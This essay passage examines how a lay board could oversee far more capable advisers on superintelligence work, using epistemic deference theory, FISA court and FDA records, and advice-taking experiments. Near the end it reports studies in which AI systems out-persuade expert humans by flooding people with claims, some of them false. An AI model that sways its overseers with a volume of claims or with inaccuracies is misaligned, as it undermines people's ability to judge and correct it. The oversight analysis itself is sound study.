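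Reviewers can sometimes find an error by asking for explanations. In 1993 Nick Katz was checking part of Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and kept asking Wiles about steps he didn't follow. Wiles eventually found that he couldn't answer one of the questions, and he needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair the proof. This worked because Wiles wanted to know whether he was wrong and Katz could recognise an inadequate answer.

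### What a lay red team could find

Suppose the board's red team consists of intelligent people with no special training in alignment, and the advisers give them a thousand pages supporting approach A.

A less able red team could still find inconsistencies. One chapter might assume that copies of the system can't coordinate, while another relies on the copies to monitor each other and report misconduct. Noticing this requires patience more than exceptional ability. The advisers might have a good answer, but the red team would have shown that the conflict needed explaining.

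They could also score the advisers' predictions, if the advisers write them down before each trial. If the advisers are 90% confident in each of twenty independent predictions, about eighteen should come true. If only thirteen do, the advisers are almost certainly overconfident, because well-calibrated advisers would get thirteen or fewer right only about once in 400 attempts. The red team should choose some of the questions, since the advisers could otherwise pick only those they already know the answers to.

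Good records make missing alternatives easier to find. The red team could compare the options in the final proposal with every approach the advisers considered in earlier years, and ask what happened to each one. This would show that approach B had been quietly dropped. It wouldn't reveal a better approach that nobody had thought of, or one that an adviser had thought of but never mentioned.

Records can also reveal conflicts of interest, such as who invented approach A and whose position depends on it. But knowing about a conflict may not change anyone's judgment. *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which telling reviewers about authors' conflicts had no effect on their ratings of real manuscripts. The reviewers believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. The board would need an automatic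 rule, such as requiring an adviser without a stake in A to review the evidence as well.

The red team could not learn from any of this whether a theory that works for small systems will hold for much more capable ones. It could check whether the advisers had contradicted themselves or ignored an objection on that question, but advisers who had done neither could still be wrong.

The board could at least estimate how many faults its red team misses. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team uses AI to hide errors in research papers and another tries to find them. Similarly, the board could ask an adviser to hide twenty faults in a report. The red team might find six of these, or 30%, along with three genuine faults. If the genuine faults were as hard to spot as the planted ones, the report would contain about ten, seven of them still undiscovered. But this estimate would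 be far too low if the genuine faults were subtler, and the board would have to rely on its advisers to make the planted ones subtle enough.

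## Is it rational to defer to better advisers, and what does a lay vote then add?

Even after the red team has found what it can, the board won't be able to check some of the advisers' answers. It could then defer to an adviser, which means adopting her judgment because it is hers, not because the board has assessed her reasons. People often defer to doctors and weather forecasters, usually with good results. But if the board defers on every question, it will approve whatever the advisers recommend, and its vote may seem pointless.

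### The case for full deference

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a demanding form of deference in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Baril's review of the book describes its main claim, which Zagzebski calls preemption. If someone is an authority for you on a subject, the fact that they believe something replaces your other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. They are an authority for you because you have carefully judged that you will do better by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Zagzebski therefore thinks that deferring is compatible with thinking for yourself, and even follows from it.

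She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. Raz also argued that anything less than full deference gives worse results, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the track record argument. If an adviser is right more often than you are, and you give her opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule her, you will be wrong as often as she is when you follow her and more often than she is when you don't.

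For example, suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and an unenhanced reviewer 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 365 questions in every 1,000, and the adviser will be right on about 332 of those. If the reviewer overrules her in a random fifth of these disagreements, their joint accuracy falls from 95% to 89%.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defines treating a forecaster as an expert as adopting her probabilities when you learn them. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, you do too. If you know something she doesn't, such as that you have secretly seeded the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would have if she also knew it, which Elga calls treating her as a guru. Similarly, the board could tell its advisers that a rival project had just closed, and then accept their revised estimate.

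*Deference done better* argues that deferring to someone involves preferring to make any decision using her opinions instead of your own. A board that deferred to its advisers in this sense about both facts and values would keep its formal authority but have no decisions left to make.

### Weighing an adviser's opinion as evidence

Elga himself thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster said it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that something was wrong with her. Zagzebski also allows that an outrageous claim can give you reason to stop treating someone as an authority. Her example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour.

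Lackey replies that a patient can recognise this advice as outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, and under preemption she is not supposed to use that knowledge. Lackey also objects that preemption would make it rational for cult members to believe their leader, and that it gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she adds an objection about experts who prey on those who trust them.

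She also objects that someone who relies wholly on an authority has no need to collect other evidence, and so has little else to rely on if they lose faith in the authority. If the board deferred for ten years and then began to suspect that its advisers' values had changed, it would have learned very little about alignment in those years.

Lackey argues that people should always treat expert testimony as evidence to weigh with everything else they know, even if it usually outweighs the rest. Juries treat expert witnesses this way, and jurors would hardly be needed if the experts' word were final. She also thinks that following an authority unless what they say is highly doubtful is a better policy than always following them.

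That policy is better only if the advice that seems doubtful is usually wrong. In Elga's example of a restaurant bill, you calculate that each person owes $28 and your equally numerate friend says $280. You can be confident that she has made the mistake, because answers that look absurd in simple arithmetic are nearly always wrong. The board can't assume the same about advice from enhanced advisers. An educated person in 1900 would have found it absurd that a moving clock runs slow, and the board wants its advisers because they might have ideas of this kind. The board could at least record which recommendations its members found absurd, and later count how many turned out well.

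The board must also avoid counting its own reasons twice. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both always replacing your reasons with an authority's and always adding the two together. If the advisers have already considered and rejected a member's objection, their estimate reflects it. She should lower the estimate because of that objection only if she has reason to think they handled it badly.

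### How a novice can judge an expert

How much the board should defer depends on how good its advisers are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has more expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since people can learn them through coaching. The board could use this test to compare two enhanced advisers. It would be almost useless for comparing an enhanced adviser with an unenhanced critic, because the adviser could probably reply to every objection even when she was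 wrong.

Agreement among experts can also mislead. A guru's thousand followers add no evidence to his own word if they would have believed whatever he said. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to share the first expert's view when it is true than when it is false. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle holds in general. In any case, if the twenty advisers tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

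Credentials depend on the judgment of whoever awards them. The first enhanced researchers would have no enhanced examiners, so their degrees would show only that they had mastered what unenhanced professors could test. Later generations could have better examiners, but the board would first have to trust those examiners.

Interests are easier for outsiders to investigate. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies. But value drift would leave no financial record. Goldman also warns that novices have great difficulty detecting a bias that a whole field shares.

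He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. This would work well for the advisers' predictions about small trial systems, but the board would have to assume that advisers who had been right about them would also be right about superintelligence.

So the board would have useful evidence from the advisers' track records on easier questions, some from their known interests, and a little from watching them argue with each other. This could justify a high opinion of their ability, but a figure such as 95% for their chance of being right on the most important question would be a guess.

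### When a reviewer and an adviser disagree

Suppose the board accepts the guess anyway. Elga's rule for disagreements is to set aside the reasoning about the disputed question and estimate each person's chance of being right if they disagreed.

He defends the rule with the example of a horse race. You and a friend are equally good at judging close finishes, and you disagree about which horse won. If you gave yourself a 70% chance of being right each time you disagreed, then after many races you would conclude that you were the better judge, without ever having learned which horses won. A board that treated every disagreement as a sign that its advisers were wrong would make the same mistake.

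With the accuracies used earlier, the adviser is right and the reviewer wrong in about 33% of cases (0.95 × 0.35), and the reverse is true in about 3% (0.05 × 0.65). When they disagree, the odds are therefore about 10 to 1 that the adviser is right. If approving an unsound plan and refusing a sound one are equally bad, the reviewer's opinion should never override the adviser's.

A veto can still make sense if approving an unsound plan is worse than refusing a sound one. Suppose again that a wrongful approval is k times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and that half of 1,000 plans are sound. The adviser recommends 475 of the sound plans and 25 of the unsound ones. With a veto over these, the reviewer would block about 16 of the 25 unsound plans, but also about 166 of the 475 sound ones. She would give up about ten sound plans for each unsound one she blocked, so the veto is worthwhile only if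 k is above about 10.

| k | Total harm if the adviser decides | Total harm with a lay veto | Total harm if the board refuses every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **150** | 235 | 500 |
| 10 | **275** | 279 | 500 |
| 20 | 525 | **366** | 500 |
| 50 | 1,275 | 629 | **500** |

The veto stops being enough once k passes about 35, because even when both people approve a plan, the odds that it is sound are only about 35 to 1. For a system that might kill everyone, k is much higher, and the board should refuse until it has much better evidence. A dangerous competitor would make refusal worse and so reduce k. The results also depend on how many plans are sound to begin with. If three-quarters are, a veto is worthwhile only when k is between about 31 and 106.

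Doubt about the adviser's track record strengthens the case for a veto. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her success on small systems doesn't carry over to superintelligence, and that she would then be right only 60% of the time. Her overall accuracy falls to 88%, and the odds in her favour when she and the reviewer disagree fall from about 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But this assumes that the reviewer is still right 65% of the time. If the reviewer is only guessing about superintelligence, her objections contain no information, so her veto adds nothing.

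### When the two make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumed that the reviewer is as likely to be right when the adviser is wrong as at any other time. That seems optimistic, because a question that is too hard for the adviser is probably too hard for the reviewer as well, and a mistaken adviser may persuade her to accept the wrong answer.

If the reviewer's overall accuracy stays at 65% but she is right in only a third of the cases where the adviser is wrong, she must be right in two-thirds of the cases where the adviser is right. She therefore objects to a third of the sound plans that the adviser recommends and to a third of the unsound ones. The board now learns nothing from her vote, since the odds that a recommended plan is sound are 19 to 1 whether she objects or approves. Goldman makes this point about followers, and here it applies to someone who often disagrees. If she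 caught even fewer of the adviser's mistakes, her objection would slightly raise the chance that the plan was sound.

The benefit of having different blind spots is smaller than the harm of sharing them. If the reviewer caught all of the adviser's mistakes but was still right only 65% of the time overall, a veto would be worthwhile once k exceeded 7, rather than 10. She would still object to more than a third of the sound plans.

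She would do better to object less often. Suppose she vetoes a recommended plan only when something looks seriously wrong, and that this happens with 2% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. In the earlier example, she would block about ten sound plans and five unsound ones, so her veto would be worthwhile if a wrongful approval were at least twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. She would miss twenty of the twenty-five unsound plans, but she would do little harm. This supports Lackey's policy of following an authority except when the authority's advice is highly doubtful, provided that unsound plans are much more likely than sound ones to raise the reviewer's strongest doubts.

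Strong doubts aren't always that reliable. The most confident participants in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 75% of the time. If they disagreed with an adviser who was right 95% of the time and whose errors were independent of theirs, the odds would still be about 6 to 1 that the adviser was right.

### Deferring about values

An adviser can be right 95% of the time about which systems are safe and still want the wrong things, so her record on factual questions gives the board little reason to defer to her about values.

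Philosophers disagree about whether deferring on moral questions is a mistake in itself. *A plea for moral deference* notes that Alison Hills (2009) is among those who call it "unacceptable", while Sarah McGrath (2011) calls it "off-putting". Hills accepts that one person can pass moral knowledge to another, as Jones and Schroeter (2014) point out in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, but she thinks the person who defers lacks understanding. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a wise friend told her so can't explain why it is wrong, or work out what the reason implies in a new case. Board members who approved a plan only because their advisers called it right would likewise be unable to explain to the public why it was right.

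Paulina Sliwa argues instead, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), that relying on moral testimony is no different in principle from relying on testimony about other subjects. Lackey quotes her argument that people who worry about their own bias may do worse by thinking further, because that reasoning may be biased too, and that good advice can stop this. Board members whose careers depended on the project might benefit from such advice.

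Even if Sliwa is right, the board still has to identify someone whose moral judgment is better than its own. McGrath observed in 2008 that people can identify experts most easily when they have an independent and uncontroversial check on who is right, and that morality has no such check. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann can't rate Beth's moral judgment without relying on her own answers to these related questions, and by those answers Beth is usually wrong. If Ann sets all those answers aside, she has no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgment.

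For the same reason, the board would probably give an adviser a lower rating if her values had changed, for better or worse. It therefore lacks a good reason to defer to her on values, though its own values may be mistaken. Her greater knowledge might still give her some claim to decide, but that is a question about political authority.

On some factual questions, the board is more likely to be right than the adviser. Suppose the board is right 90% of the time about whether the public would accept a certain outcome, and an adviser who has spent ten years among other enhanced people is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the board will be right in about 69% of their disagreements. The adviser should then defer to the board on this question, for the same reason that the reviewer should defer on technical soundness.

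### What a vote can add

A board that usually defers can still serve several purposes, some of which depend on its being willing to refuse:

- Protection against rare disasters requires the board to refuse at least the plans that look seriously wrong. If it always defers, this protection disappears, and so does the pressure on advisers to drop poor proposals before submitting them.
- A vote can test whether the advisers and the public want the same things. This purpose survives complete deference about facts, but not deference about values.
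- The need for approval can oblige the advisers to explain themselves. Lackey argues that an expert has to be able to answer questions about her judgment. In her example, a cancer specialist gives a patient a diagnosis that she has heard from a colleague, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist couldn't answer the patient's questions about it. If the board always defers, advisers could still have to publish their reasons, and outsiders could find faults in them. However, a poor explanation would no longer put approval at risk, so the advisers would have less reason to write a good one.
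- Accountability means that the public can question the people who made a decision and remove them. If the board always defers, the public can still remove its members, but this doesn't give the public any control over the advisers who are really deciding. It might even protect them, because the board would take the blame for their mistakes.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises preemption as a "Hobbesian" approach and prefers a Socratic one, in which authorities help others to understand. Advisers who worked this way might gradually make the board better at recognising plans it should refuse, but a board that always deferred would not use that understanding when it voted.

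Outsiders couldn't easily tell from the board's record whether it was still willing to refuse. The reviewer who vetoes only plans that look seriously wrong would block about 3% of the plans the adviser recommends. She would have a 56% chance of approving twenty in a row, while a reviewer who always defers would certainly approve all twenty. To tell the two apart, the project could occasionally submit a plan with a serious planted flaw, without telling the board which plan it was.

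## Do deciders in practice overrule advisers who know more?

Suppose a board has approved 97 of the 100 plans its advisers submitted. The board may approve whatever it gets, or the plans may have been good. The advisers may also have changed or dropped bad plans before submitting them because they expected the board to refuse them, in which case the board has a good deal of control that its voting record doesn't show.

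To tell these apart, an observer would need every draft, the board's questions about it, and a list of the plans the advisers withdrew. Many changes between the draft and final version would suggest that the board exercised control before the vote. If there were few changes, the project could give the board plans with planted flaws to test whether it was careless or its advisers were good. Drafts wouldn't reveal whether advisers had tailored a plan to the board without being asked. To catch that, the project could have each adviser file a sealed note, before drafting starts, describing the plan she would choose herself.

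Frequent refusals to follow advice don't prove good judgment either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Measuring either requires knowing which advice was right. Experimenters can choose questions with known answers, but real institutions often never find out whether the advice was right.

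### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people for intelligence purposes. It usually hears only from the government, and critics have long called it a rubber stamp.

The figures for 2025 can support either side, depending on whether one counts final or proposed applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, or about 3%. But the government has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider the matter, and it often changes or withdraws the application after hearing the court's concerns. The courts' administrative office counts proposed applications, including those for physical searches. Of 257 such applications, the court granted 157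 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39%.

James Boasberg, a federal judge who served on the FISA court, gives the usual defence of the court in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. He says the judges send applications back with questions, such as how the agency knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer. He also says that about 20% of applications have to change before approval.

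This is good evidence that the court does more than sign what it is given. It doesn't show how much the changes mattered, since a corrected date and a halved list of targets could each count as one modification. The judges also depend on the agencies for the facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four applications, with little chance of noticing what the FBI had left out, though they could question what it wrote.

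A board would face the same problem with its advisers, but without an advantage the judges have. The judges are experts in the legal standard they apply, so they can at least recognise a weak application if the facts are complete.

### The FDA and its advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug, but it doesn't have to follow their votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency went against its committees' recommendations 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

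A later count seems to show the opposite tendency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the agency followed 262 of 298 votes (88%) from 2010 to 2021. When it departed from a vote on a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee. It approved 20 drugs that committees had voted against and never approved five that they had supported.

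Most of the difference probably comes from when the researchers stopped counting. One year after the votes, the agency had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved only eight that they opposed, which is close to the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, it had approved most of the 22, along with more of the drugs that committees had opposed. For drugs approved after a negative vote, the median wait was 700 days, long enough for new trial results. Some of these approvals may therefore reflect better evidence rather than a refusal to take advice, although the agency rarely called the committee back to review that evidence.

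Daval and colleagues also offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The committees may convince the agency, they may predict what it would have done anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to get the vote it wants. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers' recommendations came in June 2021, when it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after what RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* calls a near-unanimous vote against it by an advisory committee. The agency based its approval on the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, a rationale it hadn't put to the committee. Three committee members resigned in protest, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. The FDA clearly had real authority over the decision, though that doesn't mean it used that authority well.

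The FDA can also avoid advice by not convening its advisory committees. They reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6% in 2021, according to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the record as strategic, with the agency using committees to gain public legitimacy and avoiding them before a controversial reversal. A simpler explanation may be that the meetings take a lot of preparation.

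Unlike the board, the FDA has deciders who are experts themselves. Its own doctors and statisticians spend months on a company's data, while committee members usually hear the case in a day or two, so the agency probably knows more than its advisers about many drugs. Its record shows that well-staffed deciders will sometimes overrule their peers, but it is much weaker evidence of what people would do with advice they couldn't understand.

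### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists have studied advice-taking in a simple experiment called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, estimates something, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance she moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

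If a decider first says 400 kilometres, the adviser says 600, and the decider revises to 480, the weight she gave the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, a tendency they called egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

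Later work has confirmed the discounting many times. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that an early review put the typical weight on advice between 0.2 and 0.3, and that a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues put it at 0.39. The meta-analysis, first published in 2022, covered 129 samples and more than 17,000 participants. If judge and adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, so people would do better to move further toward the advice.

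People gave only somewhat more weight to advisers they believed to be good (0.48) than to advisers they knew nothing about (0.37) or believed to be poor (0.32). Their beliefs about an adviser's accuracy predicted the weight they gave, but the adviser's actual accuracy did not. When they knew little about the adviser, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. Other experiments have found that people take more advice when a task is difficult. The board's questions are difficult and uncertain, so the board might rely on advice more than the average participant did.

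A weight of 0.48 on advice is still far too low when the adviser is much better than the judge. Suppose the adviser's typical error is 1, the judge's is 3, and the errors are independent. The best weight is then 0.9, which gives a typical error of about 0.95, while a weight of 0.48 gives about 1.6. The judge would do much better to copy the adviser. A board that behaved like these participants would lose much of the value of its advisers by giving their advice too little weight, even if every adviser were honest.

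Minson and Mueller (2012) found that pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did, because they were more confident, and a board of nine might be more confident still. Yaniv and a colleague found that people weighing several opinions favour those close to their own and ignore distant ones. Advice that only an enhanced adviser could give would often be far from what the board already thought, so the board might ignore it.

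*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, part of a doctoral thesis, argues that discounting advice looks irrational only because the laboratory is safe. Outside the laboratory, some advisers mean harm, and people who trust too easily can lose a great deal. A board that is unsure of its advisers' values has more reason to be careful than someone guessing distances in an experiment.

But discounting all advice by half is a clumsy defence, because advisers who expect it can exaggerate to compensate. Honest advisers would have too little influence, and dishonest ones would have as much as they wanted, unless they exaggerated so much that the board dismissed them.

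The participants were also mostly anonymous people entering numbers on a computer, with little at stake. They could move partway toward the adviser's estimate, whereas a board ratifying a plan must usually say yes or no. Even in these experiments, many people either kept their first estimate or adopted the adviser's completely, which is not visible in the average. A board that did the same would defer completely to its advisers on some plans and stick to its own view on others.

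### Advice from AI systems that outperform people

Hardly anyone has a human adviser who is far more capable than every available expert. But many people now take advice from AI systems that are better than they are at a particular task, and researchers can check each answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first answer and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. On these figures, people settled about 51% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, and would have settled about 62% correctly if they had always adopted the AI's answer.

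*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode 30.5% of the advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When people overrode the AI, its advice was correct about two-thirds of the time. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

Other experiments have found that people instead follow advice too readily. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had rigged to be wrong about half the time. In the first study, people consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was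 set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident overall.

| Study | Advice counted | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Advice that contradicted a first answer | 66% | 20% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | All advice | 28% | 61% |
| Shaw and Nave | Advice that people asked for | 7% | 80% |

The studies differ in their tasks and participants, but the differences in the second column probably explain much of the disagreement. People who have already answered have a view to defend, while someone who opens a chatbot in the middle of a puzzle may not yet have an answer to compare with the chatbot's. Whether a board resists its advisers or defers to them might therefore depend partly on whether its members wrote down their own views before the advisers spoke.

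Professional training doesn't solve either problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A board could make the same mistake if its advisers were right about a series of small trials and then wrong about a much more capable system.

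Doctors have also gained little from access to a more accurate adviser. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected the model's answers, and others may not have known how to prompt it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a modest improvement in a later trial, and signs that training doctors to use the systems increases the benefit.

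People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five difficult questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Students who never learned the answers were persuaded by the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and by the always-wrong one 48%. The board would get such feedback on small trials, but not on superintelligence.

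It isn't clear how far these results apply to human advisers. In the final experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a person's 65% of the time, but the human advisers were other participants, not experts. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 people, found that participants gave nearly equal weight to advice from a personal AI (0.41) and a human expert (0.44). An enhanced adviser would also have colleagues, a reputation and years of acquaintance with the board, which no experiment on AI advice reproduces. Deciders' inability to tell good advice from bad seems more likely to apply to human advisers too, because it comes from the deciders' own limits rather than the kind of adviser they have.

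### When deciders refuse

Deciders find it easier to refuse advice when they have formed their own view, as the FDA does with the help of its staff. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that goes further, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, twice as often as people who had received its advice and disagreed with it.

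The procedure relies on people who can solve the problem themselves. In one dataset, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and unaided they were right only 51% of the time. The procedure did worse on this task than showing people the AI's answer with an explanation. The board's staff might be no better than those readers at judging whether a theory will hold for superintelligence. They could do much more on questions such as whether a trial is large enough.

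Deciders also find it easier to reject advice when their advisers disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations more often when the members were divided. Media coverage, the committee's conflicts of interest and statements by members of the public made no measurable difference. If advisers always gave a board a single agreed recommendation, the board could not tell from it whether they had disagreed.

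However, people can wrongly reject good advice when another adviser agrees with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Overall, the teams failed to use correct help in only 3.9% of the cases where it could have improved their answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5%. The teams that were best at answering questions weren't the best at using advice, so choosing the cleverest board members wouldn't necessarily fix this.

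Time matters because questioning an adviser takes longer than agreeing with her. The surveillance court's seven-day rule lets its judges ask for changes before the formal application arrives, and they exercise much of their influence at that stage. But time alone isn't enough, since Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong answers with and without a time limit.

They also tried paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right. People still followed much of the bad advice. This tests personal accountability only indirectly, since a small payment is unlike a public inquiry, but it suggests that wanting to be right doesn't enable people to spot an error.

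Accountability could even encourage deference. A member who overrules twenty brilliant advisers and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame, while one who follows them can say that anyone would have done so. Members would have more reason to refuse if they had to defend each approval in public with their own reasons. A project founded on the belief that its advisers are far more capable than anyone else would also give its board the impression, from the start, that checking their advice is unnecessary. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that organisations which treat AI systems as authoritative encourage over-reliance among their staff in the same way.

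## Would advisers prevail by persuasion or status rather than by being right?

Advisers might win over a board with good reasons. They might also do so because they are skilled at persuading people of anything, or because the members look up to them and assume they are right.

Suppose half of the plans the advisers submit are sound, and the board approves 90% of the sound ones. If good arguments sway the board, it might approve only 30% of the unsound plans, and three-quarters of the plans it approved would be sound. If the advisers' prestige or skill at persuasion sways it, it might approve 90% of the unsound plans too. Only half of the approved plans would then be sound, which is no better than approving everything.

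### How well AI systems persuade people

The nearest thing to evidence about superhuman persuasion comes from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

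The human persuaders were elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

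| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

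When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### Why the AI systems were persuasive

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to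 think that their partner had made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 AI models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

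The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more falsehoods. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

An adviser who wanted the board to choose approach A might not need to lie. She could give the members forty true points in favour of A and let them conclude that the case was strong.

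### What carries over to enhanced people

An enhanced adviser would still talk and type at roughly human speed, and at that speed the AI did no better than well-prepared debaters. A world-class debater changed opinions by only about four points more than an ordinary person did. These results suggest that there are limits to what an enhanced adviser could talk a board member into in a quarter of an hour.

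But she would have years to persuade the members, rather than minutes. She could prepare long documents in advance, or have an AI system write them. She would also meet the members in person, and have a reputation and a relationship with each of them. The persuaders and participants in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when people already know each other. Nobody has tested whether the effect of such conversations builds up over many of them.

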